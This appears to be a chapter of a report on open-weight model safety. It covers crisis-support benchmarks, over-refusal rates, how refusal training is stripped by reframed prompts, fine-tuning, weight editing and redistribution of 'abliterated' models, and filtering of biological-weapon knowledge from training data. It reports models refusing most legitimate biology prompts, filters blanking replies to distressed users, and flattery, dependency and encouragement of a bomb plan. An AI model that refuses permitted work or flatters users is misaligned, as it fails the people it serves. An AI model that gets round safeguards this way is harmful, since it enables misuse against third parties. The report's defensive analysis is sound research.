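A larger test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of what a good reply requires. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and related crises. For each conversation, they also listed what a good reply should contain and weighted each item by importance. The median of 25 models met 71.4% of these weighted criteria, and the best met 88.4%.

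The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised a crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step towards help. The model offered some route to human support in most of those conversations, but offered none in 5.5% of a sample.

Open-weight models varied widely. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came last at 41.2%, mainly because it often failed to recognise that the person was in crisis. Its short replies may also have lowered its score, since longer replies could meet more of the criteria. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling came second of the 25 models, ahead of most closed ones. An openly released model can therefore handle these conversations well if its developer trains it to.

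Other tests found weaknesses in how open models detect and respond to suicide risk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd and Vaz (2025) worked with 43 therapists and trainees to assess the open model OLMo-2-32b. The model became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of risk, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. In *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test of suicide-risk detection in Chinese group chats, most open-weight models did worse than closed ones. Removing the surrounding conversation hurt detection more than hiding the suicide-related words, so a guard model that checks one message at a time is likely to miss people who never state their intention directly.

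A poorly targeted filter can also harm the people it should protect. In the *DistressBench* tests, Claude Fable 5, a closed model, returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. Rein and colleagues traced this to a filter but could not tell whether it belonged to the model's provider or to the service they used to reach the model. The filter blocked up to 34.2% of attempts in conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% in conversations about suicidal thoughts. It seemed to react more to hostile language than to danger. A product that puts a guard model in front of an open-weight model could also return empty replies to people in distress, unless its maker adds a fallback message with a crisis contact.

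### Eating disorders, medical advice and children

Questions about eating disorders are harder to handle than obvious threats, because the same facts about weight or diet can help one person and endanger another. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested closed models with eating-disorder prompts that included the excuse "This is for a presentation". GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to 52% of them, the earlier GPT-5 to 34%, and Ash, a system for mental health support, to 18%. These figures do not cover open-weight models, but they show how easily a thin excuse can get past built-in safeguards, even when the person giving it is unwell and does not want to harm anyone else.

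Medical advice raises a separate problem, because a model that refuses some questions can still answer others incorrectly. Meta treated unqualified medical advice as a safety category for Llama 2. Under its guidelines, replies were supposed to deal with immediate danger first, then explain the risks and give further information where possible. This training encourages caution, but a cautious reply can still contain the wrong dose. Tests of refusal measure almost none of that risk, so a pharmacy that uses an open-weight model needs to check the model's answers against reliable medical sources.

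AI tools can cause medical errors without giving advice. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes speech-to-text tools that doctors use to transcribe consultations. Researchers found that the tools had inserted racial commentary, violent language and invented treatments into patients' records. Refusal training would not have helped, because the doctors had made an ordinary request, but checking the transcripts against the recordings might have.

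Children present another difficulty, since a model usually cannot reliably identify who is typing. Developers tend to train general-purpose chat models with adults in mind, and material that suits an adult may be wrong for a child. In toxicity tests by Zhang and colleagues, chat training reduced every category of toxic output, but flirtation remained relatively high, and most models produced some even in reply to harmless prompts. An adult might not notice a flirtatious remark that would be unacceptable in a children's toy.

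*DistressBench* includes conversations with users under 18, and the models' average scores with these users were within 0.2 percentage points of their average scores with adults. This is mildly reassuring about crisis support, but it doesn't cover everyday conversations.

Long conversations, which are the normal way to use a companion app, may be riskier than short ones. Rein and colleagues also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to draw out bad behaviour from one of Google's closed models. Eighteen contained a violation. Flattery or excessive agreement appeared in 15, and emotional dependency in 10. Because of this prompting, the rate does not describe normal use, but a lonely teenager might steer a conversation in the same direction without meaning to.

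### Products with no added moderation

The maker of a product can prevent many of these problems, but only by adding the safeguards. François and colleagues point out that most closed models come with some filtering of inputs and outputs when companies sell access to them. Developers who use an open-weight model have to find such tools, make them work together and keep them running. This is harder because the available tools overlap and are often incompatible, so a small firm can easily release a product without them.

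Suppose a toy company puts a small open-weight chat model inside a talking bear. The company fine-tunes it on cheerful stories and adds no guard model. A child who talks to the bear depends entirely on the safety behaviour in the weights, which the fine-tuning may have weakened. If the company had started from a base model and taught it only to tell stories, the model might have had very little safety behaviour in the first place.

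It is hard to know how many such products exist, but downloads show that modified models reach a sizeable audience. The models that Hawkins and colleagues tested were downloaded more than 60,000 times in total in the month before the study. Law and industry standards should settle who is responsible for the moderation.

### The cost of over-refusal

The same users go without help when a model refuses too much. Like FORTRESS, the standard over-refusal test XSTest includes both safe prompts (250) and unsafe ones (200). *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measures over-refusal as the share of the safe prompts that a classifier judges the model to have refused. OR-Bench, another common test, covers ten sensitive subjects. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a version with 962 prompts and also counts indirect refusals, in which the model avoids the request without openly declining.

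Such tests are difficult by design, so their results do not show how often an ordinary user is refused. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a better estimate. The developers of Beam, an open-weight model, tested it and other models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used an AI judge to classify the replies. Beam refused 2.3% of the prompts, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 4.3%. Some prompts may have deserved a refusal, so the true rates of over-refusal are probably lower.

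A low average refusal rate can hide much higher rates for some people. In the tests for *SSP-Bench* (2026), models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Someone researching the persecution of their own community might therefore be refused far more often than someone asking for a recipe. Goel and colleagues found even higher rates in the worst models for people disclosing suicidal thoughts.

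Models can differ enormously in how often they refuse requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 95% of the paper's biology research prompts, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer than 1%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be plainly legitimate.

Models that refuse more harmful requests generally also refuse more harmless ones. In *SSP-Bench*, the correlation between models' rankings on the two measures was 0.836, where 1 would mean an identical order. Inkling's results on FORTRESS suggest that developers can improve on this trade-off. Maini and colleagues mention modest over-refusal from their method in their introduction, but report no apparent drawback in a test on 300 harmless requests. The choice of test may explain some such disagreements. In *SSP-Bench*, models' rankings on OR-Bench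 were much the same as on the researchers' own newly generated questions, while their rankings on XSTest barely matched. A developer who wants to know whether a model refuses too much should therefore use several tests, along with a sample of its own users' requests.

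## How well do safeguards hold against someone who wants them gone?

Refusal training holds up poorly against anyone who sets out to remove it. When researchers attacked 21 open-weight models, they found at least one way to break each model's refusals while leaving its general abilities largely intact. Most people don't have to remove the refusals themselves, because others have published thousands of models without them. The largest models are still too expensive for many people to run, but at least one company now sells a version of a leading model with its refusals removed.

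### Five ways round a safeguard

People get round the safeguards of an open-weight model in five main ways:

- they switch off an external filter, such as a guard model;
- they write misleading prompts, which leave the model itself unchanged;
- they train the model further so that it complies;
- they edit the weights directly to suppress refusals;
- they download a copy that someone else has already altered.

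Switching off an open model's filter takes almost no effort. Misleading prompts work on both open and closed models, but the provider of a closed model can notice repeated attempts and close the user's account.

Prompting alone can weaken safeguards considerably. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation Hadley directs, which graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from an openly harmful purpose to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Another 15% of all replies contained a warning that the request was dangerous, followed by an answer. The testers tried each prompt only once, so a persistent user would probably get more help.

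Some developers' safeguards are much weaker than others'. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the result fits the wide spread of scores on FORTRESS.

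The other three routes produce a model that complies without persuasive prompts. Hadley's pilot included two models that other people had published after removing the safety training. One model complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%.

### Why refusals are shallow

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a chat model that refuses to explain how a poison works usually still contains the explanation. To remove the refusal, someone only has to change how the model responds to the question, which takes far less training than teaching it toxicology.

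In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that part made models much more willing to answer, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Hadley notes that editing the weights in this way needs no training examples. Data filtering is more durable because it leaves no answer in the weights for an attacker to uncover.

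If a developer publishes the base weights beside the chat model, an attacker can use the base model, which has no refusal behaviour to remove. Few studies have looked directly at the misuse of base models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested some beside their chat versions and found signs that chat training affected resistance to tampering, though in opposite directions for the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Withholding the base weights would deny attackers a convenient starting point, but it would achieve little if they can remove the chat model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

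### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference between what a model will do with its refusals in place and what it can do without them. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, measures this gap for hazardous chemistry in five chat models from Meta's Llama 3 series, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The researchers compared the original models with versions whose refusals they had removed by fine-tuning or by suppressing the internal activity linked to refusal.

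They gave the models multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge. They then took the questions that a guard model had rated dangerous, rewrote them as open-ended requests and recorded how often each model complied. Multiplying the two results gives a rough measure of usable dangerous ability:

**effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance**

Larger models answered more of the chemistry questions correctly, and removing the refusals did not remove that knowledge. The original models tended to refuse the dangerous requests, while the versions without refusals mostly complied. The gap between the original and modified versions therefore widened with model size.

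Suppose, for example, that a small and a large model each comply with 10% of dangerous requests after refusal training, and with 90% once that training is removed.

| Model | Accuracy | Capability with refusals | Capability without refusals | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 28 points |
| Large | 75% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 60 points |

The large model refuses as reliably as the small one, but its gap is more than twice as wide because it contains more knowledge. A developer that publishes only refusal rates would report the same result for both. The measure is crude, since guessing on a four-option test gets about a quarter of the answers right, and choosing the correct option is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. But it shows that a refusal rate is a poor guide to what an attacker gains by removing the refusals.

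Newer open-weight models can do much more than the Llama 3 series once their refusals are removed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model Anthropic released that February.

### Twenty-one models under attack

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because researchers had tested safeguards in ways that made their results hard to compare. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Some imitated a careless developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data, while others imitated an attacker. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result.

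They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, here on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more specific and convincing answer to a harmful request. They excluded any altered model that lost more than a tenth of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, some models looked dangerous because they agreed to everything, although the alteration had damaged them so badly that their answers might have been useless.

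All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B that other research teams had specially trained to resist attacks, and Hossain and colleagues concluded that current defences of this kind largely fail. One form of hostile fine-tuning usually did the most damage.

The worst-case score is the best result from about 360 trials on each model, so it overstates what a beginner would achieve on a first attempt. It is still a sensible figure for an open release, because attackers can run the same search in private, and once one succeeds, everyone else can download the result.

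People can also remove safeguards from much larger models, although this gets harder with size and can make a model worse at other tasks. Hadley cites a demonstration on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and reports that people have stripped the safeguards from large models within days of release.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to undo, for example by simulating attacks during training so that the model learns to keep its refusals when someone changes its weights. Casper and colleagues report that, within dozens of steps, hostile fine-tuning consistently undoes the effects of the usual methods of refusal training and "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. A step is one update to the model's weights, usually based on a small batch of examples.

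Researchers who develop tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of models, the best ones last for several hundred training steps. Part of this difference may come from the units, since 300 steps with 16 examples in each batch use 4,800 examples. But outside teams also try attacks that a method's developers did not anticipate, and Casper and colleagues point out that a defence can hold against one kind of tampering and fail against another.

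A defence that lasts several hundred training steps offers very little protection. According to Casper and colleagues, even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If, for example, it cost $5 to break a defence that lasts 300 steps, one that lasts 3,000 would cost $50 to break, which would hardly deter a serious attacker. Collecting suitable training examples might be a bigger obstacle, but Casper and colleagues consider this uncertain.

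Larger models cost more to alter. Hadley cites work from 2023 in which researchers spent less than $200 to cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%. The blogger Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. A small criminal group could easily afford either amount.

Methods that do survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes it less useful to legitimate users too. Casper and colleagues think that training for tamper resistance earlier or for longer might help, but that some knowledge may be impossible to make inaccessible once a model has learned it. For now, tamper-resistant training is more useful against careless users than against deliberate attackers.

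Hadley wants developers to try to strip the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results. He writes that he knows of no major open-weight release with such a test, but OpenAI published results from hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss before releasing it, and Thinking Machines Lab did a similar audit of Inkling. These audits are less informative, though, about how much work it takes to remove the refusals, which is what Hadley wants to know.

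### The supply of stripped models

People who publish models with their safeguards removed often label them "uncensored" or "abliterated". "Abliterated" refers to a method of editing the weights. Hugging Face listed about 600 models with this label in 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of May 2026, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR. By July the site had more than 6,500 models with that or a similar label, Stokel-Walker reports.

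These counts depend on what people choose to write on their models' pages. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj collected 8,608 repositories from Hugging Face to study how people alter and redistribute open-weight models, but he used a different approach, so his total is not directly comparable with the counts by label. Many stripped models are also variants of one another, such as versions compressed for smaller computers, so the number of entries overstates the number of distinct capabilities.

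The supply of models without safeguards has grown because free software now automates the removal. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI security company, tested one such program on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others. It removed their safeguards in under ten minutes on a standard laptop, according to the law firm Akerman. The program's creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. The number of people who downloaded them is unknown, because one person can download many models and automated systems download them too.

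The release of GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a version stripped of its safeguards can appear. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The reporters Baptista and Chen write that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring, so the training is the only one of these safeguards certain to come with the weights.

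On 31 August a Palo Alto startup launched a commercial model based on GLM-5.3 with many of the usual safeguards removed (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). If Z.ai kept to its timetable, this was about three days after it released the weights. The two weeks of extra work may have improved the original model, but they did little to delay a version without refusals.

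The startup advertises its model for offensive security work and for testing other AI systems. It says it removed the original model's refusals but kept its reasoning and programming abilities. The model still declines to write sexual abuse material involving children or text about self-harm, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media, 2026), so a company can remove refusals on some subjects and keep them on others. Critics quoted in the article worry about a grey market in which firms buy unrestricted models without oversight. Wright reported in October that the startup had launched a cheaper version, in the same week that security researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites.

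### Does friction still matter?

A safeguard that only makes misuse slower, more expensive or more confusing may still stop people with little skill or patience. But each of these obstacles has limits, and some are weakening.

Model size is still the biggest obstacle to removing safeguards. Someone with a roughly $400 laptop can strip the safeguards from a small model and run it, but can't do the same with a model that has trillions of parameters. This helps because the safety gap is widest in the largest models.

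The protection that comes from a model's size does not last. Developers can train small models to reproduce much of what a large one does, and each generation of small models is more capable than the one before. Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because the barrier disappears once someone with suitable computers hosts a model stripped of its safeguards and offers it to anyone with an account. But hosting also makes central monitoring possible again, and a government can regulate a hosted service more easily than copies on private machines.

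Stripped models can also be unreliable, because removing a model's safeguards may damage its other abilities or leave some refusals in place. One person who published a stripped version of GLM-5.3 says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. These flaws make stripped models less useful for long, complicated tasks, where a small loss of accuracy at each step adds up, but they make little difference to someone who wants a threatening letter or a script for a scam call. Users can also compare versions and choose the least damaged one.

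Hosting sites can make models stripped of their safeguards harder to find. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that another stripped version by the same person was still available a month later, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but a model that no longer refuses requests is not necessarily designed for either. The site did not explain why it had removed one model and left similar ones up.

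The main argument against relying on friction is republication, which spreads the cost of one removal over everyone who uses the result:

**removal cost per user = cost of one removal ÷ number of people who use the result**

If it costs $1,200 to remove a model's safeguards and 10,000 people download the resulting copy, that is 12 cents each. If the safeguards were a hundred times as expensive to remove, it would still be only $12 each. In practice the downloaders usually pay nothing, because hobbyists, researchers and people who object to refusals on principle do the work for their own reasons. An unskilled user then only has to find the copy and run it.

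A developer that wants to keep unskilled people from misusing a model should therefore pay more attention to how stripped copies spread than to the cost of making one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering stripped models to everyone without restriction. The creator of the removal program is already working to keep it available in case hosting sites act against stripped models.

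### Evidence of real use

Researchers know far more about the supply of models with their safeguards removed than about what people do with them, because nobody monitors private copies. Evidence of their use comes mainly from online posts, police cases and the occasional attack that investigators can trace.

NPR's examples are anecdotal. A member of a chat room that supports Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI received a recommendation for the removal program. Several people on X said they had used stripped models to make pornography. These accounts show that some people with harmful aims are interested in stripped models, but they don't show that the models helped anyone carry out a crime.

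In cases of real harm, it is usually unclear whether the model's safeguards had been removed. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant, and these are linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley does not say that any of them involved a stripped model, and people have also planned violence with popular chatbots whose safeguards were in place. Arrests and prosecutions come months or years after the events, so they would not yet reflect the recent growth in the supply of stripped models.

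The AI researcher Nathan Lambert sees little sign of the predicted damage from cyberattacks. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell which model, if any, an attacker used.

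The evidence is much stronger for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have often not only removed these models' limits but also trained them to produce new kinds of material.

Stripped models also have legitimate users. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. Other people use them because they dislike being refused. The number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of misuse.

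Some of the harm may come from a stripped model's tone. It often keeps the friendly, encouraging manner it learned in chat training, even when it answers requests it would once have declined. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US research consortium on counterterrorism, told NPR that some stripped models cheerfully praised a user's idea of building a bomb. Hunter was more worried about this encouragement than about the information, particularly for isolated people with nobody to talk them out of it.

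## Can knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons be left out of a model?

Attempts to make biological or chemical weapons are rare and almost always deliberate, and a single success could kill a great many people. Refusals are poorly suited to preventing this harm, because there are few accidents to prevent and one determined group could do nearly all the damage using a model with its refusals removed. Whether the weights contain the knowledge at all matters more.

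Filtering the training data is the most direct way to keep the knowledge out. It has worked well in some experiments but made little visible difference in one widely used model.

### A filter in two stages

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed public tests of filtering against this harm. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch that differed only in their data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material.

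The filter had two stages:

1. A keyword search compared every document with a list of about 6,000 terms typical of writing about biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, read the remaining documents and separated those about biological threats from ordinary science.

The researchers tried a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter discarded everything the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter treated the main phase the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it discarded 4.96%. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the model, so the extra computing is not a serious objection to filtering.

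O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Its questions are harmless themselves but stand in for dangerous ones. A model can raise its score without the relevant knowledge, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

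The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test. On the ordinary version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models with a defence added after pretraining, so filtering left a little more of the unwanted knowledge than those defences did. The researchers found no clear loss of ability outside biology. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account on EleutherAI's blog, mentions a slight drop on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but only with the strong filter.

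### How long the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the filtered-out knowledge into the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers, drawn from the same collection as the test questions. This took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models improved, but they still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model had before any such fine-tuning.

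For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden subject. A little fine-tuning on the biology papers undid it. So did fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as the defences added later. Filtering also protects against careless downstream developers, who could undo circuit breaking without noticing.

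The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, since an attacker could easily run more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That would stop many lone attackers, but perhaps not a state or a well-funded group. Any group that succeeded could publish the retrained model, as people already do with models stripped of their safety behaviour.

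Adding false information did not help. The researchers had another AI model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed these versions into the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology taught the models enough to guess better.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. On questions from the WMDP tests, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, they measured the drop against the part of the score above that level:

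**relative reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%**

They found no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics were noisier, with gains at some filter settings and losses at others.

The 33% reduction was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, because the unfiltered model scored just 8.7 points above guessing. That left little knowledge to remove and little room to measure the effect. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

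Their study also shows how easily a filter can fail. They tested six ways of detecting harmful documents on examples written by an AI model. A large model following written instructions did best. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

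There is less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. O'Brien and colleagues studied only biology, and Chen and colleagues reported a combined score, so neither study shows how well filtering works for chemistry alone.

### Why filtering showed so little effect in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss with the filters it had built for GPT-4o, aiming especially at hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. To test the effect of that cut, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but it did about as well.

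The simplest explanation is that OpenAI removed only half of the data. If forty documents explain a technique, a model trained on twenty of them may still learn it. *Deep Ignorance* used a keyword search meant to remove nearly all such documents.

Wallace and colleagues' comparison was also looser than the other two, because they compared two different products, while O'Brien's and Chen's teams each trained the same model with and without a filter. Some of OpenAI's tests required a model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, which depends on reasoning as well as recall. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a fact, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether such models therefore need more extensive filtering. They also think that results may depend on how a developer builds the filter. Outsiders can rarely check this because, as EleutherAI complains, developers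 who mention filtering do not describe their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computing to predict medical text as well as the model trained with documents removed, and more than 7,000 times less to match the one trained with words and phrases hidden. Models trained with the second method scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

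So the result for gpt-oss is better evidence against partial filtering than against filtering in general. But nobody has published a controlled test of filtering on a model close to the size of gpt-oss, and the encouraging experiments used models much smaller than those people would want to misuse.

Wallace and colleagues found their result mildly reassuring in one way, because if removing the biology data had so little effect, an attacker might gain equally little by training gpt-oss on more such data.

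### What a filtered model can still do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant summary was in the prompt. This matters more as people connect models to search tools that fetch such papers automatically.

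The researchers reply that the model adds little, because anyone who can find a paper with a search tool could read it without the model. That is fair where the paper states a fact plainly, but less convincing for a beginner who can find the paper but can't understand it, because language models are especially good at explaining difficult text.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made the model fail on the subject even when the prompt contained the answer. The two defences therefore complement each other against someone who only writes prompts. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the summary, every combination of defences failed.

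A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings, such as which conditions or reagents worked, that a model can learn only from particular documents, but it concedes that strong general reasoning may still recover some of it. Fragments that slip past the filter make this easier. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through the English web pages it was trained on. Filtering showed little effect in gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, as O'Brien's team did not do with its models, but a single case cannot establish the reason.

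### What legitimate biologists lose

The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a weapon, so filtering out one removes some of the other. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that *Deep Ignorance*'s classifier caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged in that group, and the rest were harmless. O'Brien's team chose to flag too much rather than too little, and considers the classifier's accuracy an engineering problem that developers can solve.

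Researchers who need knowledge that was left out of a model can give the model the relevant papers or fine-tune it on them, but attackers would use the same methods. A weaker filter inconveniences scientists less but also stops fewer attackers. A developer that publishes the weights cannot offer one version to universities and another to everyone else.

Developers of specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, have accepted this loss. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the training data for Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and that the data for ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. The developers relied on this safeguard although researchers had not tested how well it resists fine-tuning in such models.

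### Keeping the knowledge in removable parts

A developer could try to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model instead of discarding it. The developer could then keep the complete model for vetted scientists and publish a version without that part.

Shilov and colleagues did this by reserving some of a model's parameters for a restricted subject. Each training example normally adjusts parameters throughout a model. In their method, examples labelled as part of the restricted subject adjust only the reserved parameters, and ordinary examples train the rest of the model to work without those parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

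Their main advantage over filtering is that they tolerate labelling mistakes. When a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. With these methods, once the reserved parameters have specialised in a subject, unlabelled documents on that subject also mostly adjust those parameters, so much of what the model learns from those documents is removed with the rest of the knowledge stored there.

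The researchers tested the method on a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million for a model that had "unlearned" it after training. Relearning took just as much fine-tuning after strict filtering, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The new method preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects for the same loss of biology, but it needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

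Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language) its own small module. The developer can switch any combination of modules on or off after a single training run, whereas filtering the training data requires a new run for every version. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module gave nearly the same result as filtering, and both methods removed the restricted subject more thoroughly in larger models.

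Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dangerous modules before an open release. They do not know how later chat training would affect the separation. Their fine-tuning attack also used only about half a million tokens, a tiny fraction of what O'Brien's team used.

These methods require a developer to train a new model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge within models that others had already trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. They added new experts, trained them on hazardous material and steered related text towards them. They then deleted the new experts and used an unlearning method to suppress the hazardous knowledge left in the rest of the model.

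The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material left out.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted, remainder suppressed | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Developer fine-tunes the whole model, then deletes the experts | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
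| Experts deleted first, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Standard unlearning only, then fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

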